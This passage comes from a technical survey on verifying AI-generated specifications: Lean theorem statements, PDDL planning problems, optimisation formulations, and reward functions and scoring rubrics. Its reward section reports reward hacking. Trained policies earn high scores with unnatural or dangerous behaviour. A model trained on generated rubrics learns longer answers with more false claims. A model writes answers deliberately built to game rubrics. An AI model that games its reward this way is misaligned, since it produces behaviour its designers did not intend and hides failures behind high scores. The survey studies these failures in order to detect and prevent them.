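The correction is too pessimistic because it treats one failed proof as ruining the whole test. If failures are independent, each probe exposes the error with probability 0.31 × 0.93, or about 0.29, and 16 probes are enough. Independence is doubtful, though, because a candidate that makes one implication hard to prove probably makes the others hard too.

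The measured results also fall short of what the formula predicts. The main experiment used 32 probes. If the system divided them evenly among the four kinds of error, 8 would target changed types, and the formula would predict that they catch at least 92% of those errors, but the method caught 66%. One likely reason is that α is an average, and some errors are much harder to expose than average.

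Another problem is that the theorem counts an error as caught as soon as one probe exposes it, but the system accepts a candidate if the share of probes with the expected result is 0.93 or above. With 32 equally weighted probes, one unexpected result leaves a score of 0.97, so the system still accepts the candidate. The measured detection rates are better evidence than the theorem's guarantee.

### Models as judges

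Asking an LLM directly whether a formal statement matches its source is cheap, and researchers have tried to make the answer more precise by breaking it into parts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use Lean to find the first mistake in a written proof. Before a Lean result counts as strong evidence, a model scores how faithfully the Lean statement keeps the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning of the step:

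score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

If the conclusion scores 0, the total is 0 however good the premises are. Each premise has less influence because the premise score is an average. Completely losing one of five premises lowers the premise score from 1 to 0.8, and the total by only about 11% if nothing else changes. If that premise was essential, the check of overall meaning or a separate threshold for important parts has to detect the loss.

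Their system also checks small steps separately. Otherwise, if a proof goes from a to b and from b to c, a strong prover may prove directly that a implies c, even if one of those steps is wrong. With GPT-5.4, the system located the first error, or correctly found none, in 81% of 350 olympiad problems, compared with 72% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. The result supports the combination of small steps, Lean and scoring, but doesn't show how accurate the faithfulness score is on its own.

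FaithAlign, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, requires a model to link each phrase of the informal text to the Lean code that expresses it, and to label each link faithful or unfaithful. A phrase with no counterpart, such as a hypothesis the Lean code omits, gets a link with one empty end. The model also receives the relevant definitions, conventions and assumptions from the source. In the ProofNet case, a link would join the sentence saying that F stands for the real or complex numbers to the Lean code that mentions only the complex numbers.

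Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating 460 statements with 4,982 links, and found at least one defect in 296 of the statements. The best of eight models, OpenAI's current flagship GPT-6 Astra, had an F1 score of 47.8% on defects. F1 combines the share of real defects that a model finds with the share of its reported defects that are real, and gives only partial credit when the model marks too much or too little text. A score of 47.8% therefore doesn't mean that Astra accepts half of all wrong statements.

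The share of defective statements in which Astra found every defect is easier to interpret. It was 34.3% overall, but only 4.5% for statements with two or more defects, which works out to about 70% for statements with just one. Astra also failed to link 68.6% of the defects that depend on context. Repairing every defect a model lists doesn't show that a statement is faithful, because the list is probably incomplete if the statement had more than one defect.

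Judges do worse when they lack the information to decide. In a second test, Feng and colleagues withheld the informal context and assumptions from 146 items. Without them, 85 of the items have reasonable readings that lead to different verdicts, so the right answer is "undecidable". The best model gave that answer for only 24 of the 85 (28.2%). If a user pastes a single exercise into a prompt and asks whether the Lean version is faithful, a confident yes may depend on a guessed convention.

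### Choosing a method

The methods need different tools and miss different errors.

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip check | A formal language in which a tool can decide equivalence | Anything lost in the first translation that later steps don't restore |
| Description compared with the source | An LLM to describe and an LLM to compare | Details that ordinary English hides, such as null or the type of a number |
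| Probes | A prover and correct probes | Changed types, and true theorems that differ from the intended one |
| LLM judge | The source's definitions and conventions | Second and later defects, and errors that depend on context |

Every method except the round-trip check compares the formal statement with something derived directly from the source, but an LLM still has to read that source. If the model that writes the probes also assumes V is a complex vector space, it won't write a probe about the real numbers. Formalizing the original text twice, as in Maji's study of clinical trials, can reveal an omission that occurs in only one version, but not a misreading that both share.

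For a single important theorem, reading the Lean statement and its definitions beside the source is usually quicker than building any of these checks. The reader can try the cases where formalizations often go wrong, such as the empty set, zero, and real instead of complex numbers. With hundreds of statements, the automatic checks can help decide which ones an expert should read first. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using their method this way, and they warn that errors could spread through mathematical libraries if people treat certified statements as correct without expert review. An LLM judge used for this sorting should receive the source's conventions and the Lean definitions along with the two statements, and its instructions should allow it to answer that the text doesn't settle whether they match.

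## Checking planning problems and optimisation models that solve without error

In many systems that plan or optimise with an LLM, the LLM writes the problem in a formal language and a solver searches for a valid plan or an optimum. The solver guarantees its answer only for the problem as written. If the solver returns an error message, the system can send it back so that the LLM can repair what it wrote. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that this helps only with pure coding errors, which account for 21–31% of failures. When the LLM gets the problem wrong, there is usually no error message.

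### A goal in PDDL

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard language for planning problems. A domain file describes the available actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocks World, where a robot arm stacks blocks, this is the goal of putting block a on block b and block b on block c:

```
(:goal (and
  (on a b)
  (on b c)))
```

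A state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes, so the state after an action is

(current facts − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

To put a on b, for example, the arm must be holding a, and b must be clear, with nothing on top of it. The action adds the fact that a is on b and deletes the fact that b is clear. A plan succeeds if it ends in a state that contains every goal fact, whatever else is true there.

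A planner can detect an impossible goal, such as one that requires both `(on a b)` and `(on b a)`. But if the LLM leaves `(on b c)` out of the goal, the planner finds a shorter plan that only puts `a` on `b`, which is valid for the incomplete goal.

### How Planetarium compares two planning problems

Comparing a generated goal with a reference word by word doesn't work, because correct goals can be written differently. Suppose the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. If these are the only blocks, the finished tower must stand on the table with nothing on a and the arm empty, so adding those facts to the goal changes nothing. But if there is a fourth block d, c could stand on d, or d could be on top of a, and the same additions would rule out towers that the original goal allows.

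Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, designed a test that takes this into account. It has four steps:

1. Turn the start and the goal of each problem into graphs. Every object and every fact becomes a node, and each fact has edges to its objects. Labels on the edges record the order, so "a on b" differs from "b on a".
2. Settle the easy cases. If the numbers of objects differ or the starting states don't match, the problems differ. If the complete graphs already match, the problems are equivalent.
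3. In the remaining cases, add to each goal every fact that is true in all the goal states the planner could reach from the start.
4. Join the start and goal graphs of each problem, and look for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two joined graphs identical.

The goal without `(on b c)` fails this test. Step 3 can't restore the missing fact, because b could be on the table instead. If the request is only for "a tower of height 3", the test compares the starts and the goals separately in step 4, so the tower can be made of any three blocks.

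The matching does not use the objects' names, so if a and b both start on the table and no other fact distinguishes them, the goals "a on b" and "b on a" count as equivalent. This makes sense for a puzzle, but a user who wants the red block on top would need the colours stated as facts.

In 2024, 96.1% of the problems that GPT-4o wrote could be parsed and 94.4% could be solved, but only 24.8% were correct. So for about 70% of the requests, a planner would have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that solvability can be poor evidence of correctness.

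Planetarium's test is for grading LLMs. It requires a correct reference problem, which someone with a new request does not have. It also assumes that the generated problem and the reference share the same domain file, and it has efficient versions of step 3 for only three domains.

### When the LLM also writes the rules

An LLM that writes the domain file has to state what each action requires (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 101 domains, using descriptions that explained the actions in general terms but left the LLM to infer the preconditions and effects. Without any repair, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, had F1 scores below 60% on both. Most of the errors the researchers examined by hand were missing preconditions or effects. Feedback from a syntax checker raised GPT-4o-mini's share of valid domains from 48.5%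 to 72.3%, but a domain with a missing precondition can still be syntactically correct.

An LLM judge was little help in finding these errors. Human annotators and an LLM separately looked for mistakes in domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and their verdicts agreed barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.10). Newer models may be better judges, but it would be sensible to compare their verdicts with human ones on a sample before relying on them.

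*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, does much better on a different measure. It has an LLM agent write and repair both files, using a syntax checker, a planner and a second LLM that reviews the plan. The reviewer sees the original description and the plan but not the PDDL, so the formal details can't distract it. The researchers ran each final plan in a simulator the agent couldn't access. PDDLCoder's plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3% for adapted versions of earlier PDDL-writing methods and 74.5% for LLMs that planned directly.

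The simulator tests one plan, and a plan can work even if the domain file is wrong. In one of the benchmark's domains, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs but can't move a ring that lies under another. In one problem, the blue ring starts on the red peg and the red ring on the pink peg, and each ring has to go to the peg of its own colour. If the LLM leaves out the rule about rings underneath, the plan still works when the planner moves the blue ring first. But if the red ring goes first, it lands on top of the blue one, and the next move fails in the simulator. Without the rule, the planner ranks both orders equally, so chance may decide whether the error shows.

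Laule and colleagues therefore don't claim that the generated PDDL is equivalent to the original. For a single task, a working plan may be all the user needs. Someone who wants to reuse the domain file should test it from several starting positions, including some in which one ring covers another.

### The right optimum from the wrong formulation

An optimisation model, also called a formulation, can be wrong and still give the right optimum. Suppose a factory makes a profit of 2 (in thousands of euros) on each sedan and 3 on each SUV. A sedan needs 1 tonne of steel and an SUV needs 2, and the factory has 240 tonnes. Its paint shop can handle 180 cars. For x sedans and y SUVs, the formulation is:

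maximise 2x + 3y

subject to x + 2y ≤ 240 and x + y ≤ 180

The best plan is 120 sedans and 60 SUVs, for a profit of 420. Suppose the LLM adds a constraint nobody asked for, y ≤ x, so that the factory can't make more SUVs than sedans. The best plan already meets this constraint, so the solver still returns 420, and comparing that with the correct answer doesn't detect the error.

New data can expose the error. If the profit on an SUV rises to 5, the correct formulation gives 120 SUVs and no sedans, for a profit of 600, while the one with the extra constraint gives 80 of each, for a profit of 560. A tester who doesn't know what the error is can still try data that push the answer to an extreme, such as making one product far more profitable than the rest.

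In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had operations research experts label 6,292 LLM-generated solutions, each consisting of a formulation and its code. For some LLMs, up to 31.1% of the solutions with the right optimal value still contained an error. The paper distinguishes 83 types of error. In one example, a rule of "exactly two" becomes "at most two", which makes no difference when the best plan uses two anyway. In another, a variable that should be a whole number can take fractional values.

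The reference answers can be wrong too. Peran and colleagues report error rates of 15–54% in the labels of common optimisation benchmarks, so a correct formulation may fail the comparison.

*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the formulations themselves instead of their optimal values. As in Planetarium, the test turns each formulation into a graph, with a node for every variable and constraint and edges that carry the coefficients. It gives each node a colour based on the node's own data, such as the profit on a car or the limit on steel, and then repeatedly updates the colour based on the node's neighbours. If the two graphs end up with different colours, the formulations differ. Identical colours don't always mean identical graphs, so the researchers proved a condition under which they do, and the test checks for this condition before accepting a match.

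In the car example, the extra constraint adds a node, so the graphs differ whatever the profits are. The graph test also works on data that has no solution. In ORGEval's tests with random data, more than 60% of the formulations became infeasible, so they had no optimal values to compare.

The best LLMs in that study, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, wrote matching formulations for 54.8% of the problems. Only 2.3% of their programs failed to compile, so about 43% compiled but didn't match. Some of that 43% may be correct, because the test accepts only differences in naming and order. For instance, adding x ≤ 180 to the car formulation wouldn't change the problem, because the paint-shop limit already implies it, but the formulation would no longer match.

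Good formulations can differ much more than that. In one case from *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 used a variable for every production quantity, while an expert used a price for labour and one bound for each block of production. Both formulations reach the same optimal value, but GPT-5.5's took about 236 times as long to solve. A graph test would classify the two as different problems.

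### Changing a number and solving again

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference formulation to compare against. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a formulation by changing its data and checking whether the optimum changes. For example, if the request mentions a paint shop with room for 180 cars, reducing that number almost to zero should lower the profit. If the profit stays the same, the constraint is probably missing.

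An LLM lists the constraints and the cost or revenue terms that the request mentions. The program then multiplies each capacity or cost by 0.001, each demand or revenue by 100, and any other number by 0.01, one at a time. For an original optimum z and a new optimum z′, it calculates

r = |z′ − z| / |z|

A value of r below 5% triggers a warning and a repair. Between 5% and 30%, the result counts as uncertain, and the program only records it. Above 30%, or if the problem becomes infeasible, the constraint or term counts as present.

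Suppose the LLM leaves the paint shop out of its formulation in the car example. The best plan is then 240 sedans, for a profit of 480. Cutting the paint shop's capacity from 180 to 0.18 has no effect on this formulation, so r is 0 and the program issues a warning. In the correct formulation, the same cut reduces the profit to almost nothing.

A correct formulation can also trigger a warning. Suppose the factory can resell up to 10 trailers at a profit of 1 each, which raises total profit from 420 to 430. Cutting this limit almost to zero lowers profit by only 2.3%, so the program reports the limit as missing even though the formulation includes it.

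ReLoop's safeguard against bad repairs can also discard good ones. As the paper describes it, the program undoes any repair that changes the optimum by more than 4%. Restoring the forgotten paint-shop limit lowers the profit from 480 to 420, a change of 12.5%. Read literally, the rule would undo this repair and keep the faulty formulation. Missing constraints with a large effect are the most important to restore, so a person should look at any repair that the program rejects for this reason.

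Lian and colleagues tested the full system on 190 retail problems of their own. A typical problem involves several products over 4–8 periods, with 10–30 constraints that affect one another. Short shelf lives, for example, limit how early a shop can order, while long delivery times force it to order early. Before any checking, one LLM's formulations had a feasible solution for 91.1% of the problems but were correct for only one problem (0.5%).

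With the strongest LLM, ReLoop raised the share of correct results from 22.6% to 31.1% and the share of programs that ran from 72.1% to 100%. The perturbation test accounts for only part of this improvement, because ReLoop also has the LLM work through four stages before it returns code. The researchers found that the four stages helped most on complex problems, while the perturbation test helped most where a formulation had a single, local defect. Even with both, more than two-thirds of the programs ran but gave wrong results.

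### Tests with no false alarms, and what they miss

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, replace ReLoop's thresholds with rules that every correct formulation must obey. Each number in the request has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement, a cost or a reward, and optimisation theory determines how the optimum may respond when that number changes. Their tests include the following:

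- A larger capacity can't make the best result worse, and a higher requirement can't make it better.
- When a capacity or requirement changes in equal steps, the cost at the middle value can't exceed the average of the costs on either side. (This applies to cost minimisation with fractions allowed.)
- If a requirement depends on a resource, removing the resource must make the problem infeasible.
- Making an activity prohibitively expensive must give the same minimum cost as forbidding it.
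- Setting every requirement to zero must bring the minimum cost to exactly zero.
- Swapping all the numbers of two interchangeable products must leave the best result unchanged.

A violation proves that the formulation doesn't use the numbers as the request describes. In one report, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsened the optimum from 3,540 to 3,890, which can't happen if the budget is only an upper limit.

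The swap is especially useful because it changes several numbers at once. In the car example, each sedan now earns a profit of 3 and uses 2 tonnes of steel, while each SUV earns 2 and uses 1 tonne. The best plan becomes 60 sedans and 120 SUVs, and the profit is still 420. The table shows how the swap and ReLoop's test perform on three faulty versions.

| Formulation | Best profit | Best profit after the swap | ReLoop's test |
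|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 420 | 420 | No warning |
| Extra constraint: no more SUVs than sedans | 420 | 400 | No warning |
| Steel in each SUV counted twice | 380 | 360 | No warning |
| Paint-shop limit missing | 480 | 480 | Warning |

The swap exposes both errors that ReLoop's test misses, but not the missing paint shop limit. Removing the resource would expose the missing limit if the factory also had to fill an order, for example for 50 cars. No plan could fill the order with the paint shop closed, so a formulation that still has a solution must lack the limit. Without an order, making no cars is a valid plan, so the test doesn't apply.

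The swap also depends on someone establishing that the two products are interchangeable. Without a trusted formulation to show this, the method uses the generated one, where an extra constraint could make the products look different and prevent the test from running.

Li and Hai prove several limits on what such tests can detect:

- Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number is invisible to any test of this kind. It is also harmless, because the best decisions stay the same.
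- If a constraint never affects the result in any of the test runs, those runs can't reveal whether it is right, wrong or missing.
- If one number is consistently off by some factor, as with the steel that counts twice, changing that number alone can't reveal the error. A swap can, provided the products are interchangeable.
- The rule about prohibitive costs has only a weaker counterpart for rewards. An activity with no reward may still help to meet a requirement, so setting its reward to zero can give a better result than forbidding it.
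- A test with a threshold like ReLoop's can't pass every correct formulation and still detect anything. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% would clear the limit of 10 trailers, for example, but a limit of one trailer would still trigger a warning.

On 326 correct formulations of textbook problems, these tests raised no false alarms, while the researchers' own version of ReLoop's test flagged 54.9%. The tests detected 56.1% of the main formulation errors that the researchers introduced, and 40.4% of the altered formulations whose optimal value was still right. Passing them is therefore weak evidence of correctness. Checking one formulation takes about 25 solver calls of a few milliseconds each, so the tests are fast enough to run every time.

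The guarantee against false alarms holds only if each number's role is identified correctly. For the 326 textbook problems, the roles came from existing annotations, but in practice an LLM has to extract them from the request and may mistake a minimum for a maximum. When Li and Hai examined LLM-generated formulations that had the right optimal value but failed a test, they traced only 23.2% of the failures to real defects in the formulation. A further consistency check removed most of the false alarms caused by misread roles. When a test fails, it is therefore worth checking the extracted role against the request before changing the formulation.

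### When the mathematics and the code agree

LLMs often write the formulation twice, first as mathematics for people to read and then as code for the solver. If the two differ, a reviewer's approval of the mathematics doesn't show that the code is correct. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver for logical formulas to compare the two, much as the round-trip check compares two formal versions of a traffic rule.

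The solver looks for a plan that the mathematics allows but the code forbids, then for one that the code allows but the mathematics forbids. If the code omits the paint shop, the second search can return the plan of 240 sedans. The solver also looks for two plans that the mathematics and the code rank differently. If it proves that all three searches have no solution, and at least one plan is possible, the two versions describe the same problem for that set of data. The comparison covers every possible plan, not just the best one, so it would detect the extra constraint y ≤ x if only one version contained it.

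The researchers applied this to 3,034 problems from 12 benchmarks, with LLMs of six sizes. When the two versions disagreed, the system rebuilt one from the other or had the LLM revise the code, then checked the result again. The table gives the share of all outputs before and after repair. The last row is the difference between the other two.

| Outputs | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
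| Mathematics and code match | 43.2% | 88.2% |
| They match and the answer is correct | 25.2% | 40.2% |
| They match but the answer is not correct | 18.0% | 48.0% |

The repair produced more correct outputs with matching mathematics and code, but even more outputs where the two match and the answer disagrees with the benchmark. Errors in the benchmarks may explain some of these disagreements. Still, rebuilding the code from faulty mathematics gives faulty code that matches it. As with the round-trip check, only a comparison with the request can reveal an omission that the mathematics and code share.

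ORSMT can also make that comparison if it can first translate the request into formal requirements. It then looks for a plan that both versions allow but a requirement forbids. It leaves undecided any part of the request it can't translate, instead of counting it as satisfied.

Zhang and colleagues also compared repair methods on the 1,905 outputs whose mathematics and code disagreed. Their own method, which votes among the repaired versions that pass its checks, produced a correct result with matching mathematics and code for 50.9% of them. Opt-Verifier, which relies on an LLM to judge the structure and the solution, reached 49.4%, and ReLoop reached 44.8%. ReLoop was at some disadvantage because it tests how the code responds to new data and never compares the code with the written mathematics.

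Someone with a single formulation and no reference can often check it most easily by solving a tiny version of the problem with an obvious answer. For example, if there is only enough steel for one car and an SUV is worth ten times as much as a sedan, the factory should make an SUV. The person can also test a plan known to be acceptable in practice, such as last month's production schedule, by fixing the variables to its values. If the problem is then infeasible, either the formulation contains a constraint that the factory doesn't have, or the schedule broke a rule that nobody had noticed. If a plan known to be unacceptable, such as one that paints 200 cars, is feasible when tested the same way, the formulation is missing a constraint.

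## Checking reward functions and scoring rubrics written by AI

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, adjusting its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to score higher on a reward function. Unlike a contract, which can reject a program, a reward function only gives each policy a score, so one missing term can change which behaviour the agent learns.

Suppose a user wants a delivery robot that is fast but doesn't damage anything. The intended reward is speed minus twice the damage, but an LLM writes a reward that counts only speed.

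| Policy | Speed | Damage | Intended reward | Generated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The learner picks A, and the user loses 3 units of intended value. If the reward subtracts w for each unit of damage, A scores 10 − 3w and B still scores 7, so the learner makes the right choice, B, only when w is above 1. A penalty of 0.5 leaves A ahead with 8.5. Since any penalty above 1 works for these two policies, a generated reward can differ from the intended one and still be good enough. This depends on how it ranks the policies that the agent could learn, especially those at the top.

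### How an LLM writes and revises reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. The process has four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. The system trains a policy on each reward function that runs.
3. A fitness function scores the trained policies, and the system keeps the reward function behind the best one.
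4. GPT-4 receives a summary of how the fitness score and each part of that reward changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

For each task, the search started from scratch five times and ran for five rounds each time. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks.

The fitness function came from the benchmarks, so people had already decided how to measure success. For some tasks it records only whether the robot succeeded. For a simulated robot called Ant, the measure is forward speed, according to *RF-Agent* (2026), which uses tasks from the same collections. If the fitness function counts speed and ignores damage, the search will keep a reward that produces policy A, however many rounds it runs. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls Eureka's reliance on this human-engineered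 "oracle" its key limitation. Eureka is useful when someone has a good measure of success that is hard to train on directly, such as a signal that appears only once the task is complete, but it doesn't establish that the measure is good.

Ma and colleagues also taught a humanoid robot to run using a person's written comments in place of the fitness score. They showed 20 people a video of the resulting policy and a video of the policy from the original search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments, which had a safer and more stable gait but ran a little slower.

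### High scores for unwanted behaviour

A larger comparison, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), tested six published methods of this kind and two new ones on four sets of robot tasks. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark score for robot arms handling objects (0.78), but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26).

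On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters considered all 9 unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable scores. The LLM-written rewards can't be the only problem, since the benchmark's reward also fails to distinguish walking from hopping while facing backwards.

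In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though it once pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward for the patient's preferences. Some methods replace the benchmark score with an AI model's judgement of video frames, but force is hard to see in a video, so the researchers recommend giving the model the measurements it needs.

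The correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both of them authors. The raters also agreed less about whether a movement looked natural (0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). However, the measured force doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and few people would count rocking in place as walking.

Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is because later rounds mainly adjust the weights of existing terms. If so, a penalty missing from the early drafts will probably stay missing.

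### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended questions, such as medical ones, developers often use a rubric as the reward. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. An LLM writes the criteria from the question, sometimes using reference answers too, and another LLM grades each answer against them. The reward is the share of points the answer earns.

A rubric can have the same flaw as the speed reward. Suppose it gives 5 points for the right dose of a drug, 3 for listing the side effects and 2 for making no false claims. An answer with the right dose, the side effects and a false claim earns 8 points. An answer that gives only the right dose earns 7, so training would favour the answer with the false claim.

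AI-generated rubrics often have no penalties. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), the rubric checks only whether the answer names the right capital, so an answer that does this but gets another fact wrong still earns full marks.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) looked for such flaws using questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question demands a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no prevention trials and gives no such probability. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model awards 20 points for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials exist, and another 30 for stating one number and not hedging. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an answer explaining that the evidence doesn't support any number scored 36.

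The researchers had 11 models write rubrics for 150 such questions. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score highly, whether or not it was honest. A rubric failed if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one and broke a list of rules about what the evidence supports. The failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

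These rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer broke the rules. In a separate test on 45 of the harder questions, the researchers changed only that model and kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed. The failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The questions are also deliberately awkward, so the study doesn't show how often rubrics for ordinary questions fail. Asking for care isn't enough to prevent these failures. With an added instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, the rate on the 45 questions fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, and only the Sonnet 5 drop was larger than chance would easily explain.

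### What happens when a model trains on a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions using automatically generated rubrics. To separate the grader's errors from errors in the rubric, they had a panel of three stronger models grade the same answers.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, among the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the errors, the grader gave credit for a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. Putting each requirement in its own criterion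 can make this error less likely.

A better grader doesn't correct the rubric. After medical training with the stronger grader, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

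| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more false claims. A likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depends on whether the content is correct or on what the answer should avoid. The researchers didn't test whether heavier penalties would prevent this, and they trained only once in each set-up. HealthBench, a set of rubrics written by physicians, puts 22.5% of its weight on correctness and avoidance, but its questions are different, so the gap can't be attributed to who wrote the rubrics.

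Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts on individual criteria with those of human graders. The panel's F1 scores were between 79% and 81%, about as high as the agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. This is evidence that the panel applies a criterion much as an expert would, but an expert might have chosen different criteria. Testing that would require experts and a model to write rubrics for the same questions, which none of these studies did. The preference for the original model's answers also comes from LLMs, which may value brevity more than patients or doctors do.

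### A written reward as evidence of intent

If a reward is likely to be incomplete, an agent could treat it as a clue to what its author wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how. They assume that an author tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by the author's real standards, in the situations the author had in mind. In symbols:

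P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the value, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations. β measures how reliably the author picks good rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward.

For example, suppose the delivery robot's author wrote "speed". The intended reward is equally likely to be speed alone or speed minus twice the damage, the author could have written either one, and β = 1.

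If the author had in mind a crowded building where policies A and B are both possible, leaving out damage is evidence that the author doesn't care about it. An author who cares only about speed gets a value of 10 by writing "speed" and 7 by writing the other reward, so the probability of writing "speed" is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁷), or about 95%. For an author who cares about damage, the values are 4 and 7, and the probability is about 5%. After reading "speed", the robot should therefore lower the probability that damage matters from 50% to about 5%.

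If the author was thinking of an empty hall with nothing to damage, both rewards produce the same behaviour there. The probability that damage matters therefore stays at 50%, so a cautious robot that later enters a crowded building will avoid collisions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested simulated robots in a grid world, using a reward function that covered dirt, grass and a target but not the lava the robots later encountered. Robots that inferred the designer's intention and planned for the worst plausible case entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. However, this caution also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good.

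### When the author is a model

The inference relies on a link between what the author wants and what the author writes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states the assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. An LLM, however, has only the request to work from. If the request doesn't mention damage, the LLM may well write "speed" whether or not the user cares about damage. The two probabilities in the crowded building are then equal, so the omission is no evidence about what the user wants. A robot that treated the reward as human-written would put the chance that damage matters at 5%, when it should still be 50%.

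Eureka's search keeps rewards that produce high fitness in the simulator, so inverse reward design would recover whatever the fitness function measures. Sixteen drafts that all omit damage are also far from independent evidence, because the same model wrote them from the same prompt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of random mistakes and left systematic errors to future work.

None of these papers tests inverse reward design on rewards written by a model, so this argument rests on the method's assumptions. It also suggests a remedy, which is to have a person watch the trained policy in several situations. If the person approves the policy, that is evidence of what they want in those situations. The team should record which situations the person saw so that it knows where the reward lacks this evidence.

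### Practical checks

A person can test a reward before any training by ranking a few sample behaviours and comparing the result with the reward's ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

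and runs from −1 to 1. Add two behaviours to the delivery example: C, with speed 5 and no damage, and D, which stays parked. The intended ranking is B, C, A, D, but the speed reward gives A, B, C, D. Four of the six pairs agree and two don't, so the coefficient is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Without A, the coefficient is a perfect 1. The sample therefore has to include behaviour that is fast and harmful, or the test can't reveal the missing penalty. The ranking may need a second look as well, since people often revise their criteria while grading.

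In a study with 11 practitioners, the success rate of choosing a reward that trained a good policy rose by 41% when they had access to the coefficient. The study was small and used a simple test environment, but the check takes few resources.

Rankings can also show whether a penalty is large enough. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it ranks above a parked car. If someone would rather leave the car parked than accept that crash rate, the crash penalty has to be larger than 90.

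After training, someone should watch videos of the highest-scoring policies and read the logs of force, speed and energy alongside them. The equivalent for a rubric is to have an LLM write a bad answer that earns full marks, then see how an honest answer scores. It also helps to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's without using the rubric, and to check whether the trained model's are longer.

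To find missing penalties, a reviewer can list what the simulator measures and the reward ignores, and ask what the agent could sacrifice for a higher score. Existing penalties need testing too. One reward function that Ma and colleagues print as an example of GPT-4's revisions has a term called "angular velocity penalty", which applies when an object spins faster than 0.5. For a spin v above that limit, the code subtracts

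0.2 × e^(−5(v − 0.5))

The deduction is almost 0.2 just above the limit but only about 0.001 at a spin of 1.5, so the term penalizes the fastest spinning least, the opposite of what its name suggests. Calculating it at two speeds is enough to reveal the problem.

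## What human reviewers can judge, and how to ask them

Automatic checks of a specification usually still need a person to confirm an expected output, compare a theorem with its source, or decide whether a rule is what the company wants. How well people do this depends a lot on what the tool shows them. People did poorly in several experiments that showed them the formal text itself.

### Reading assertions

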